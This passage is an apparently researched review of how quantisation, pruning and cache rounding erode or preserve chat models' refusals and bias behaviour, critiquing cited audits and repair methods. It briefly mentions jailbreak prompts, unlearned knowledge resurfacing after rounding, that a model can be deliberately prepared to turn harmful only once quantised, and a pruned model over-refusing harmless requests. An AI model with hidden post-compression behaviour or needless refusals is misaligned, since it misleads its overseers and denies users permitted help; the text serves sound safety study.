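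A false approval occurs when a compressed model passes the quality check although its safety has fallen. Suppose that 10 of 100 compressed models have lost much of their refusal rate, and a quality check approves 85 of the 100, including 8 of those 10. Then 77 of the 85 approvals, or 91%, are correct, even though the check missed most of the models it was meant to catch. Approving all 100 models without a check would have been correct 90% of the time.

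Perplexity can also cause false alarms. When Rath and Maliakkal pruned Gemma to 50% sparsity with Wanda, its perplexity rose by 46.5%, but its share of stereotypical answers did not change. The same pruning made Mistral far more biased, as described earlier, while its perplexity hardly rose. A developer who looked only at perplexity would therefore approve the model that had become more biased.

### Correlations pooled over several models

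A quality score can correlate strongly with safety across a set of models and still be useless for deciding whether to approve one of them. Take two invented model families, each tested at three levels of precision:

| Model | Quality score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, 16-bit | 90 | 95% |
| Family A, 8-bit | 86 | 85% |
| Family A, 4-bit | 82 | 75% |
| Family B, 16-bit | 60 | 40% |
| Family B, 8-bit | 61 | 30% |
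| Family B, 4-bit | 62 | 20% |

Over all six rows, the correlation between quality and refusal is 0.97, almost entirely because family A's models have higher quality and also refuse more. Within family B, quality rises slightly while the refusal rate halves, so the 4-bit version would pass a quality check. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. For a decision about one compressed model, the relevant correlation is the one within its family.

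### An audit of 51 models and formats

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested quality as a proxy for safety on 51 combinations of model and storage format. The six models come from four families (Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-2) and have up to 7 billion weights. Six of the combinations are baselines, at 16 bits or the highest precision available, and the other 45 are quantised copies. Most copies use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at about 8 to 2 bits per weight. The rest use AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits.

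The quality battery has 735 prompts per row, including summaries, questions, code and creative writing. Its main scores are BERTScore, ROUGE-L and a coherence score. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer, and ROUGE-L measures the wording they share. The safety battery has 468 prompts that test refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), truthfulness and social bias.

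Kadadekar paired quality and safety measures in 36 ways and computed each correlation separately for each model. All 36 correlations were positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore, for example, rose with the refusal rate in three models and fell in the other three. These results don't support a rule that works across models, but they also don't prove that the models have opposite trends, because each correlation rests on a handful of formats and six models would all agree only 3% of the time if each direction were a coin toss.

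The stronger evidence comes from individual rows. Kadadekar calls a row a hidden danger if refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline. In practice the 2-point limit applies only to falls, and quality can rise by any amount. A near case allows quality to fall by up to 5 points. Nine rows met the rule, and there was one near case:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
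|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

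The AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher on quality after rounding, but its refusal rate fell by 62 points. A developer who checked only quality would see an improvement, though a careful one might investigate such an odd rise. A stricter check that flagged any quality change of more than 2 points, up or down, would catch only five of these ten rows. It would approve the other five, whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points.

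Kadadekar's full procedure, which includes the safety tests, rejected 14 of the 45 copies. If those 14 include all nine hidden dangers, a quality check with a 2-point limit would have approved nine of them.

The milder GGUF formats did much better. These are the largest changes in refusal in each format, as judged by a language model:

| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal, points |
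|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1, and 1 near case | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The number in a GGUF format's name is roughly its bits per weight. Q3_K_S nominally has fewer bits than AWQ but did far less damage, so precision alone cannot explain the contrast. The formats also ran in different software, and programs can differ in how they prepare a prompt, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with rounding.

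The two tables also differ slightly. The first lists a loss of 13.64 points for a Q3_K_S copy, but the judge's results show no change above 8.2 points in that format. By those results, the copy would not be a hidden danger.

### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar also looked for a cheaper warning sign. Copies that had lost refusals tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways and to write longer ones. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four features of a model's refusals: the share that use the commonest opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and average length. Each feature's change from the baseline, ignoring its sign, is rescaled to a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1, and

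$$\text{RTSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ are larger for features that correlated more strongly with the loss of refusal. Copies that score 0.10 or more go on to a full safety test.

This rule sends 22 of the 45 copies for testing and catches all ten dangerous ones, including the near case. But Kadadekar chose its weights, scaling and cutoff using the same 45 copies. Leaving out one copy at a time and refitting the weights and scaling gave the same result, but other copies of the same model stayed in the data, so this check does not show how the index would perform on a new model. Even if the ten cases were independent and new, catching all ten would be compatible with a true catch rate of about 72%.

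On these data, a much simpler rule would also catch all ten rows. Testing every copy in AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S or Q2_K would take 23 tests instead of 22, though this rule, too, was chosen after seeing the results. The index doesn't save much work either, because it requires the copy's replies to harmful requests, and collecting those is most of the work of a refusal test.

### How the counting of refusals affects the result

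A program that counts refusals by looking for set phrases can miss refusals that are worded differently. Suppose a parent and its copy both refuse 90% of harmful requests, but the copy's wording is less predictable. If the program recognises 90% of the parent's refusals and 70% of the copy's, it will report a fall in the refusal rate from 81% to 63%, although the true rate is the same.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured this kind of error in eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. After the weights were rounded to NF4, a 4-bit format, the average refusal rate fell by 4.7 points according to an improved phrase matcher. After calibration against human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points. The human labels are uncertain because they cover only 100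 answers and the two annotators often disagreed.

Errors of this size cannot explain Kadadekar's largest falls. A judge model also found falls of more than 50 points, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, kept all ten rows in the dangerous category. It is harder to explain why Abbas and colleagues found almost no change in Llama-3.2-1B. Over 520 harmful requests, the NF4 copy failed to refuse only 0.4 points more often than the 16-bit model, whereas the AWQ copy lost 62 points in Kadadekar's audit. The two 4-bit formats may affect this model that differently, or something other than rounding may have gone wrong with the AWQ copy.

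Until someone repeats the audit, it is safer to rely on its general pattern than on its most extreme results. One independent researcher carried it out, and language models did the judging, without any human labels. Its prompts are single requests in English, so it offers little evidence about long conversations. Its largest models have 7 billion weights, so it also offers little evidence about large commercial systems.

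### Answers that change behind a stable average

A compressed model's safety score can stay stable even when many of its answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed this for accuracy in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* by counting "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right when they compressed a model. Six quantisation schemes kept average accuracy within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Flips also increased steadily as they pruned a Llama 2 model with Wanda, even while its accuracy barely changed.

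Wrong answers change more often than right ones, which helps offset the fact that a wrong answer on a four-option question has only one way to become right. When the researchers quantised the largest Llama 2 model to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers changed and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose it began with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It would lose 30 of them and change about 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If two in five of those changed to the right option, it would gain 21. Accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, although 51 answers had switched between right and wrong.

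Wrong answers change more because the model chooses them by a narrower margin, which a small disturbance can reverse. On a broad knowledge test, this model's top option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in answers about social groups. They made 50 quantised versions of ten chat models and compared each with its parent on 13 sets of questions. Even when the average bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased. The 21% comes from open-ended conversations labelled by a classifier, which sometimes detected changes that weren't there. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, which needed no classifier, 13 to 14% of answers switched.

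The parent's uncertainty was useful here too for predicting which answers would change. Answers with high uncertainty changed 10 to 20% of the time, and those with low uncertainty changed less than 2% of the time on most question sets. The uncertainty does not indicate whether answers will become more or less biased.

The effects also differed between groups. Averaged over its quantised versions, Qwen2.5-14B gave 10.3% fewer biased answers about short people and 7% more about men. (Hua and colleagues also report a gap of up to 33 points within one model, but the two figures behind it come from different models.)

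A developer cannot safely choose a model by comparing the parents either. In the conversation test's ranking from least to most biased, simple 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B from fifth to first and Llama-3.2-1B from second to fourth. Results from another size in the same family are no more reliable. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that all five quantisation methods reduced biased answers in the 135-million-weight SmolLM2 and increased them in the 360-million-weight version.

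### Rounding the cache

Refusal can also collapse when the model's weights are unchanged. As a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so operators often store it with fewer bits.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They counted the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance when they rounded the cache. The point at which refusal collapsed ranged from 6 bits to 2 bits. Results for five of the models, on 520 harmful requests, were:

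| Model | Collapse begins at | Refusals lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 bits | 90.3% at 4 bits | 1,803 times the original at 6 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% at 4 bits | 1.03 times the original at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 51.6% at 3 bits | Clearly higher at 3 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 bits | 58.1% at 2 bits | Already 31.0 at 3 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% at 2 bits | Collapses at the same point |

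Xu and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as silent, which is true of Mistral. It lost nearly a sixth of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3%, so it would have passed a perplexity check. Qwen's loss was not silent, because its perplexity rose enormously. At that level of damage, much of what the classifier counted as compliance may have been nonsense. A perplexity check would have made the opposite error with Llama, which had high perplexity at 3 bits but had lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

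A developer cannot find the threshold by extrapolating from milder compression. Gemma lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. The threshold also depends on which values the format can represent, not just on the model and the number of bits. With an 8-bit cache, Qwen lost 0.2% of its refusals under simulated rounding to evenly spaced values, but 7.1% and 30.3% under two 8-bit formats that a widely used serving program offers.

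The same researchers devised a diagnostic that uses 20 prompts to choose a repair for a model. It has better support than the wording screen because it worked on a model family they had kept out of the study, where the chosen repair restored 97.2% of the lost refusals. But the diagnostic is itself a small safety test, since it requires rounding parts of the cache and counting the lost refusals.

### Loss, individual answers and refusal

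Average loss is much easier to predict, at least with the scaling laws for models compressed during training, but it does not show which abilities a model has lost. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes two quantised models whose perplexity changed by nearly the same amount, although one lost twelve times as many definitions of rare words as the other.

Researchers can also estimate how many individual choices will change. For each position in a text, take the parent's probability $p(v)$ and the copy's probability $q(v)$ for every possible next token $v$. The total variation between them is

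$$\text{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|.$$

If the parent gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the copy gives them 0.5 each, the total variation is 0.1. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) averaged this over many positions for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, including pruned ones. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. This rule needs no fitting to a particular model, though it overestimated how many tokens would change on computer code for two new models. It predicts how many choices change but not how serious those changes are, and Felicio did not test refusals.

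Neither loss nor the number of bits reliably predicts refusal. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights and registered the main tests before collecting the data. After default 4-bit rounding, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the change was not purely an improvement. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those prompts. But when its reply had already begun in a compliant way, it went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

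MXFP4 raised loss the most in all three models but did not cause this shift in Qwen. Of two other formats that use 5 bits per weight, only one caused it. Kaya also added random errors to the weights, as large as the real rounding errors, which moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. The total size of the rounding error therefore does not determine whether a copy will refuse more or less. Kaya's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B did not show the extra refusals, and Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same model refused 23 points less often than its parent.

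The parent's refusal rate is a reasonable estimate of the compressed copy's when a developer rounds the weights to 8 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies differed significantly from its parent, Kadadekar's stayed within 2.6 points, and only one of the eight models Abbas and colleagues tested changed significantly, refusing more often. But the judged outcome changed on 3 to 10% of prompts in Kaya's main test, so the parent's answer to a single request is a less reliable guide than its overall rate. At 4 bits, the changes differed in both direction and size between studies, so a developer has to test each copy.

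A refusal test also can't stand in for tests of other kinds of safety. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports models that still refused harmful requests while their open-ended answers became more biased. The paper suggests that safety training makes models refuse plainly harmful requests by a wide margin, so rounding rarely changes the outcome. Kadadekar's results suggest that not every model has such a margin. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that refusal, instruction-following and compliance with deceptive prompts deteriorated independently under quantisation, and that the deception test was more sensitive than the refusal test.

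## Which weights carry safety behaviour, and why compression can disturb them

One possible explanation for why a compressed model stops refusing harmful requests is that compression may lower its general capacity, making it worse at recognising such requests just as it becomes worse at arithmetic. If so, many abilities should decline together, and a small model of equal capacity should be about as unsafe.

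The other explanation is that refusals depend on a small set of weights, or on one pattern in the model's internal signals, and that compression happens to damage those weights or that pattern. Safety could then decline while other abilities remain intact. Two models of equal size could also differ widely in safety, depending on which weights they kept, and protecting the right weights should preserve refusals with little downside.

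In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 lost quality and safety together, which fits a general loss of capacity. The copies of Llama-3.2-1B that lost most of their refusals while their quality scores rose are harder to explain this way.

### Evidence for concentration

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave early evidence that a model's safety depends heavily on a few of its weights. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, summarise the finding as showing that losing as little as 3% of the weights can compromise safety. But that 3% was deliberately chosen, and in the tests of models for small devices, magnitude pruning removed 20% of the weights without clearly lowering the overall refusal rate.

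The finding does not show that ordinary compression damages these weights in particular. A method that removes half of all weights without regard to safety would, on average, remove half of the critical ones and half of those that every other ability needs.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, in which researchers copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Copying the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of harmful requests as copying the attention parts. This may be partly because the MLP blocks hold more weights, about four times as many in the Llama-3.1-8B design. Better evidence that safety behaviour is concentrated in certain weights is that copying only selected MLP blocks could give a better balance of safety and general ability than copying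 them all.

Adding another safety-trained block sometimes made the model refuse less. The effect of one block therefore depends on the others, and the number of damaged weights would poorly predict how many refusals a model has lost.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that some attention heads respond to signs of harmful intent in the request, while others contribute to the refusal as the model writes its answer. Some MLP neurons also play a part. Strengthening these components made models safer and left their general ability largely unchanged. If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, compression could disrupt either one.

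### The refusal direction

A model's internal signal at one point in a text is a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. On average, the arrow points somewhere different for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Earlier research found that a single direction of difference largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for this refusal direction in two Llama chat models after compressing them. To compare the direction $a$ in the parent with the direction $b$ in the compressed model, they used the cosine similarity,

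$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.

The quantised models scored at least 0.99 and the pruned ones between 0.34 and 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this explains why quantised models are safer than pruned ones. But they report safety results only for the pruned models, and those results fit the explanation poorly. Every pruned model in this table has lost half its weights:

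| Model | Similarity to parent's direction | Harmful requests answered | The same, with text added to get round refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, parent | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2, Wanda, safety sample | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2, Wanda, ordinary sample | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2, magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, parent | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3, Wanda, safety sample | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
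| Llama 3, Wanda, ordinary sample | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Two of the Llama 2 models have directions almost equally similar to their parent's, at 0.35 and 0.34, but one answered 17% of the plain harmful requests and the other 60%. In each family, the Wanda model whose direction stayed closer to the parent's was the less safe of the two under attack. The low similarities may also be partly an artefact, because for most of the pruned models Chhabra and Khalili took the direction from a different layer or place in the prompt than for the parent. Both stayed the same only for the Llama 3 model that scored 0.90.

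The sample of text seems to matter more than the direction. Pruned models stayed safer when Wanda measured signal strength on harmful requests and refusals than when it used ordinary instructions. Weights that matter for refusals may therefore look unimportant on ordinary text, so a general-purpose pruning method would be likely to remove them. However, the test used only 100 requests, drawn from the same collection as the safety sample, so part of the advantage may not carry over to other kinds of request.

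Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models by strengthening the parent's refusal direction in one layer. In the Llama 2 model pruned with Wanda using ordinary text, the added text then succeeded on about 14% of requests, down from 24%. The magnitude-pruned model answered about 48% of plain harmful requests, down from 60% but still three times the parent's rate. No score on five tests of general ability fell by more than 2 points. The direction evidently has some influence on refusals in pruned models, but strengthening it did not undo most of the damage from magnitude pruning.

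A change of direction is even harder to reconcile with the results for the quantised models in Kadadekar's audit. Their refusal directions all kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the parent's, even in models whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 points. But cosine similarity ignores length. The signals (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a similarity of 1, although the second is a tenth as strong. Quantisation might weaken the refusal signal without changing its direction, or it might disturb the later layers that act on the signal. Kadadekar leaves the signal's strength for future work.

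Kadadekar also looked at individual neurons, labelling as "safety-associated" the 5% in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, which is consistent with concentrated damage, but the extra error appeared in the AWQ and GPTQ copies generally, not specifically in those that had lost refusals. This part of the audit covered only 11 quantised copies, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between the extra error and lost refusals. A neuron can also respond to the topic of a harmful request without contributing to the refusal.

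### How rounding can erase a late change

Compression could also undo safety training without hitting any special set of weights. Safety training comes late, and it might make a small change to a great many weights. Coarse rounding can hide such a change even when it is spread across the whole model. A common way to round a weight $w$ to $N$ bits is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

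where $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group and $\Delta$ is the step between neighbouring values. If the largest weight is 2, the step at 4 bits is 0.25. Suppose a weight is 0.62 before safety training and 0.60 after it. Dividing by the step gives 2.48 and 2.4, which both round to 2, so both weights become 0.50 and the change is gone. At 8 bits the step is about 0.016, and the two weights become 0.625 and 0.594, which are still different.

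The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantised unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. When the unlearning method was also designed to protect general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before quantisation, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

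One test gave the models the start of passages from the Harry Potter novels and scored how closely they continued the original text, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Model | Unrounded | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning, method A | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| After unlearning, method B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

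Method A trains the model away from the novels while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's. Method B treats the novels as unwanted answers and continues ordinary training on other text. In the last row, 4-bit rounding does not produce the text of the novels in a model that never learned it, so the unlearned models must still have held the information.

The 83% figure needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to 89% for method A, but the 89% is 75.6 divided by 85.3, the original model's score after 4-bit rounding. Against the unrounded original, it would be 76%. Averaging the paper's text and question scores for all the methods that protect general ability shows that the 4-bit models kept about 62% of the unrounded original's score.

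Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, to avoid harming other abilities, whereas the main training of Llama 3 8B used a rate of up to 0.0003. The weights before and after unlearning are therefore very close, and most of them round to the same values at 4 bits.

A change can survive rounding without exceeding the step, contrary to their account. It only has to carry the weight across a boundary between two rounded values. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a shift of 0.02 with a step of 0.25 takes 8% of them across, and each of those moves by the full 0.25. The average shift is still 0.02, but it comes from large jumps in a few weights instead of a small change in all of them. Their explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because it does not show why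 a change in this form would stop working.

A larger change to the weights can survive rounding, but it can also harm the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most closely linked to the unwanted text. With method B, the 4-bit model then scored 0 on the novels, but its score on related material it was meant to remember was 43.2, compared with 53.2 without the fix. With another unlearning method, the fix caused the model's scores for truthfulness and factual recall to collapse.

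These experiments did not test refusals. But if safety training also makes small changes to the weights, 8-bit rounding should preserve refusals better than 4-bit rounding, and it generally did in the studies of quantised chat models. The number of bits does not fully explain those results, because Kadadekar found large differences between 4-bit formats. Someone can also deliberately prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation.

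### Keeping or improving safety at the same size

Four experiments from November 2025 to April 2026 tested compression methods that take safety into account when choosing which weights to remove or how to round the rest. They test whether these choices affect a model's safety, or whether only its size and precision matter. None compared the compressed model with a small model trained at the same size, so they don't test whether pruned and small models behave alike.

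Patel and colleagues changed how pruning chooses which parts of a model to remove. Their method prunes while the model is running. For each batch of prompts, it sends a small sample of the signal through a few layers and compares the result with stored patterns from harmful and harmless prompts. If the result is closer to the harmful patterns, the method keeps some of the channels that are most active on harmful prompts and chooses the rest by the usual score. It keeps the same number of channels either way.

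With 30% of the channels removed, the refusal rate was 57% with this protection, 38% for the same pruning method without it, and 32% when channels were removed at random. The paper attributes these figures to Llama 2 but then gives smaller gains for the same model, so one of the two sets probably belongs to Qwen2.5. For Gemma 3, the third model, the relative gain over unprotected pruning was only 13%.

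The comparison holds computation equal but not storage, because the whole model has to stay in memory. The method also includes a detector of harmful prompts, which may account for some of the benefit. The paper's accuracy figures measure whether the pruned models refuse the right prompts, not how much the protection reduces general ability.

Quantisation can take safety into account through its objective. Many methods adjust a model before rounding to keep its outputs close to those of the unrounded model. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a second term, which pushes the model away from its base version, the one without instruction or safety training:

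$$\text{loss}=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_{\text{quantised}})-0.75\;\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{quantised}}).$$

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probabilities, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The adjustment uses 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no harmful requests, but it requires access to the base model.

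Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and internal signals to 4 bits and measured accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge:

| Model | Unrounded chat model | Best ordinary method | With the safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

For Llama 3.1, the new term recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and average accuracy on 11 general tests barely changed (65.5 against 65.3). Adjusting Llama 2 with the new term took about 26 minutes on one data-centre GPU, only slightly longer than the 22 minutes for the best ordinary method. On Qwen2, the gain of 0.3 points is too small to mean much.

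The Llama 3.1 result may be somewhat inflated, because Wee and colleagues appear to have chosen the factor of 0.75 using the same model and the same test. The score was 58.1 with a factor of 0.5 and 59.0 with a factor of 1. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick out the safe answer, which is different from refusing a request. However, the group also reports better resistance to jailbreaks for Qwen2.

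Rounding can even make a model safer. Fine-tuning a chat model often weakens its refusals, especially if some of the examples are harmful. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on data with between 0 and 20% harmful examples, then used 8-bit quantisation to repair the model. In each layer of the original chat model, they found a boundary between its signals on harmful prompts and those on harmless ones. They then chose rounding settings that would preserve the fine-tuned model's outputs on harmless prompts and push its signals on harmful prompts back to the correct side of the boundary.

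Averaged over the five datasets, the model's harmful score on a set of dangerous requests fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. With the best competing repair, the harmful score was 12.7%. The procedure took 1.4 GPU-hours, compared with 14.5 for the fine-tuning itself.

The main comparisons do not include the same models after plain 8-bit rounding, so they do not isolate the effect of the safety objective. Plain rounding is unlikely to explain such a large drop, since it changed refusals very little elsewhere. The main results also omit how often the repaired model refused harmless requests, which is a more serious gap.

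Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, did measure this. They removed weights that contribute more to a model's unsafe answers than to its safe ones. One version removed 3% of the weights uniformly across the model in a single pass. The other searched for the best parts to prune, step by step, and stopped at about 3%. Results for the 7-billion-weight Mistral chat model were:

| Version | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Conversation score, out of 10 |
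|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Single pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Step-by-step search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The two pruned models are nearly the same size, but one can hardly hold a conversation and the other remains fairly capable. The search may have removed somewhat less, because Si and colleagues kept the version that did best on separate prompts. It took 41 minutes and used 18 gigabytes of GPU memory. A faster version took under 8 minutes and did slightly worse. The full search on a model with 23 billion weights took more than four and a half hours.

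The paper understates the loss of general performance by describing it as minimal. The pruned Mistral refused twice as many harmless requests as before and lost almost a full point on the conversation test. Only part of its safety gain comes from refusing more of everything, since refusals rose by 37 percentage points on harmful requests and by 23 on harmless ones. A 12-billion-weight Mistral model had a better trade-off. Its unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.3%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.7% to 25.3%.

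Removing weights made these models safer, whereas a general loss of capacity would be expected to make them less safe. The pruned Mistral also predicted the text of harmful requests about as well as the unpruned model did, so it had probably not become worse at understanding them. But it gave a much lower probability to the first token of an unsafe answer.

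## How developers and regulators treat compressed models in use

A safety test covers the weights the model had at the time of the test, so the result may not hold if the developer later prunes the model or rounds its weights. Some of the models that companies release were compressed before safety training, and others after it.

### Released models

Meta made its small Llama 3.2 models, which have 1 and 3 billion weights, by pruning followed by distillation, according to a copy of its model card hosted by NVIDIA. Distillation used the outputs of Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights as training targets. Training used up to 9 trillion tokens of text. Post-training, the stage that trains a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, followed a recipe similar to Llama 3.1's. It came after pruning, so the 16-bit chat models were trained to refuse at their final size. This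 puts them in a better position than the chat models that most of the safety studies pruned and did not retrain.

Meta also released four quantised models, two at each size. For one of each pair, Meta simulated the rounding during extra training so that the model could adapt to it. For the other, it used SpinQuant. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes all four as "functionally equivalent to the BF16 versions" (the 16-bit models). The phrase appears in advice about prompts, where it mainly means that a prompt written for one version will work on the other. That both versions refuse the same requests is a stronger claim, and supporting it would require comparing their answers to the same harmful and harmless requests one by one. Kadadekar and Abbas's group got conflicting results from other 4-bit copies of the 1-billion-weight model, but neither used Meta's methods, so their results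 do not settle how Meta's own versions behave.

NVIDIA made its Minitron models with the same prune-and-distil recipe that Mistral now uses for Ministral 3. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) compares Minitron's benchmark scores with those of separately developed models of similar size, such as Phi-2 and Gemma. It reports that the 8-billion-weight Minitron needed 40 times fewer training tokens than NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron-3 8B, but this count excludes the tokens used to train the larger model it was pruned from.

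*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes later versions made from Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, distilled on 94 billion and 380 billion tokens respectively. To choose which layers to drop, the developers looked for the run of consecutive layers whose removal least reduced accuracy on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. A layer that helps the model recognise harmful requests could look expendable on such a test.

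The depth-pruned Minitron was released without further training after distillation, so anyone who wants a chat model has to add it. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* describes one such attempt, in which the model stayed far below its parent in mathematics and programming even after extra fine-tuning. The paper treats this as only suggestive evidence because the pruning ratio, data and later training all differ from those in its own experiments.

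These recipes specify the order of pruning and training, but not which version went through safety tests. The developers' paper for one released model specifies which version was tested.

### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Llama Guard is a family of safety classifiers that developers run alongside a chatbot to label each request, or each request and answer together, as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Meta made a version small enough for a phone. The team started with the Llama 3.2 model of about 1 billion weights, which had already been pruned.

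| Step | Change | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 billion weights at 16 bits | 2.8 GB |
| Pruning | 16 layers to 12, and 8,192 neurons per MLP block to 6,400 | 2.1 GB |
| Rounding the main layers | Weights to 4 bits, internal signals to 8 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Rounding the input table | 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
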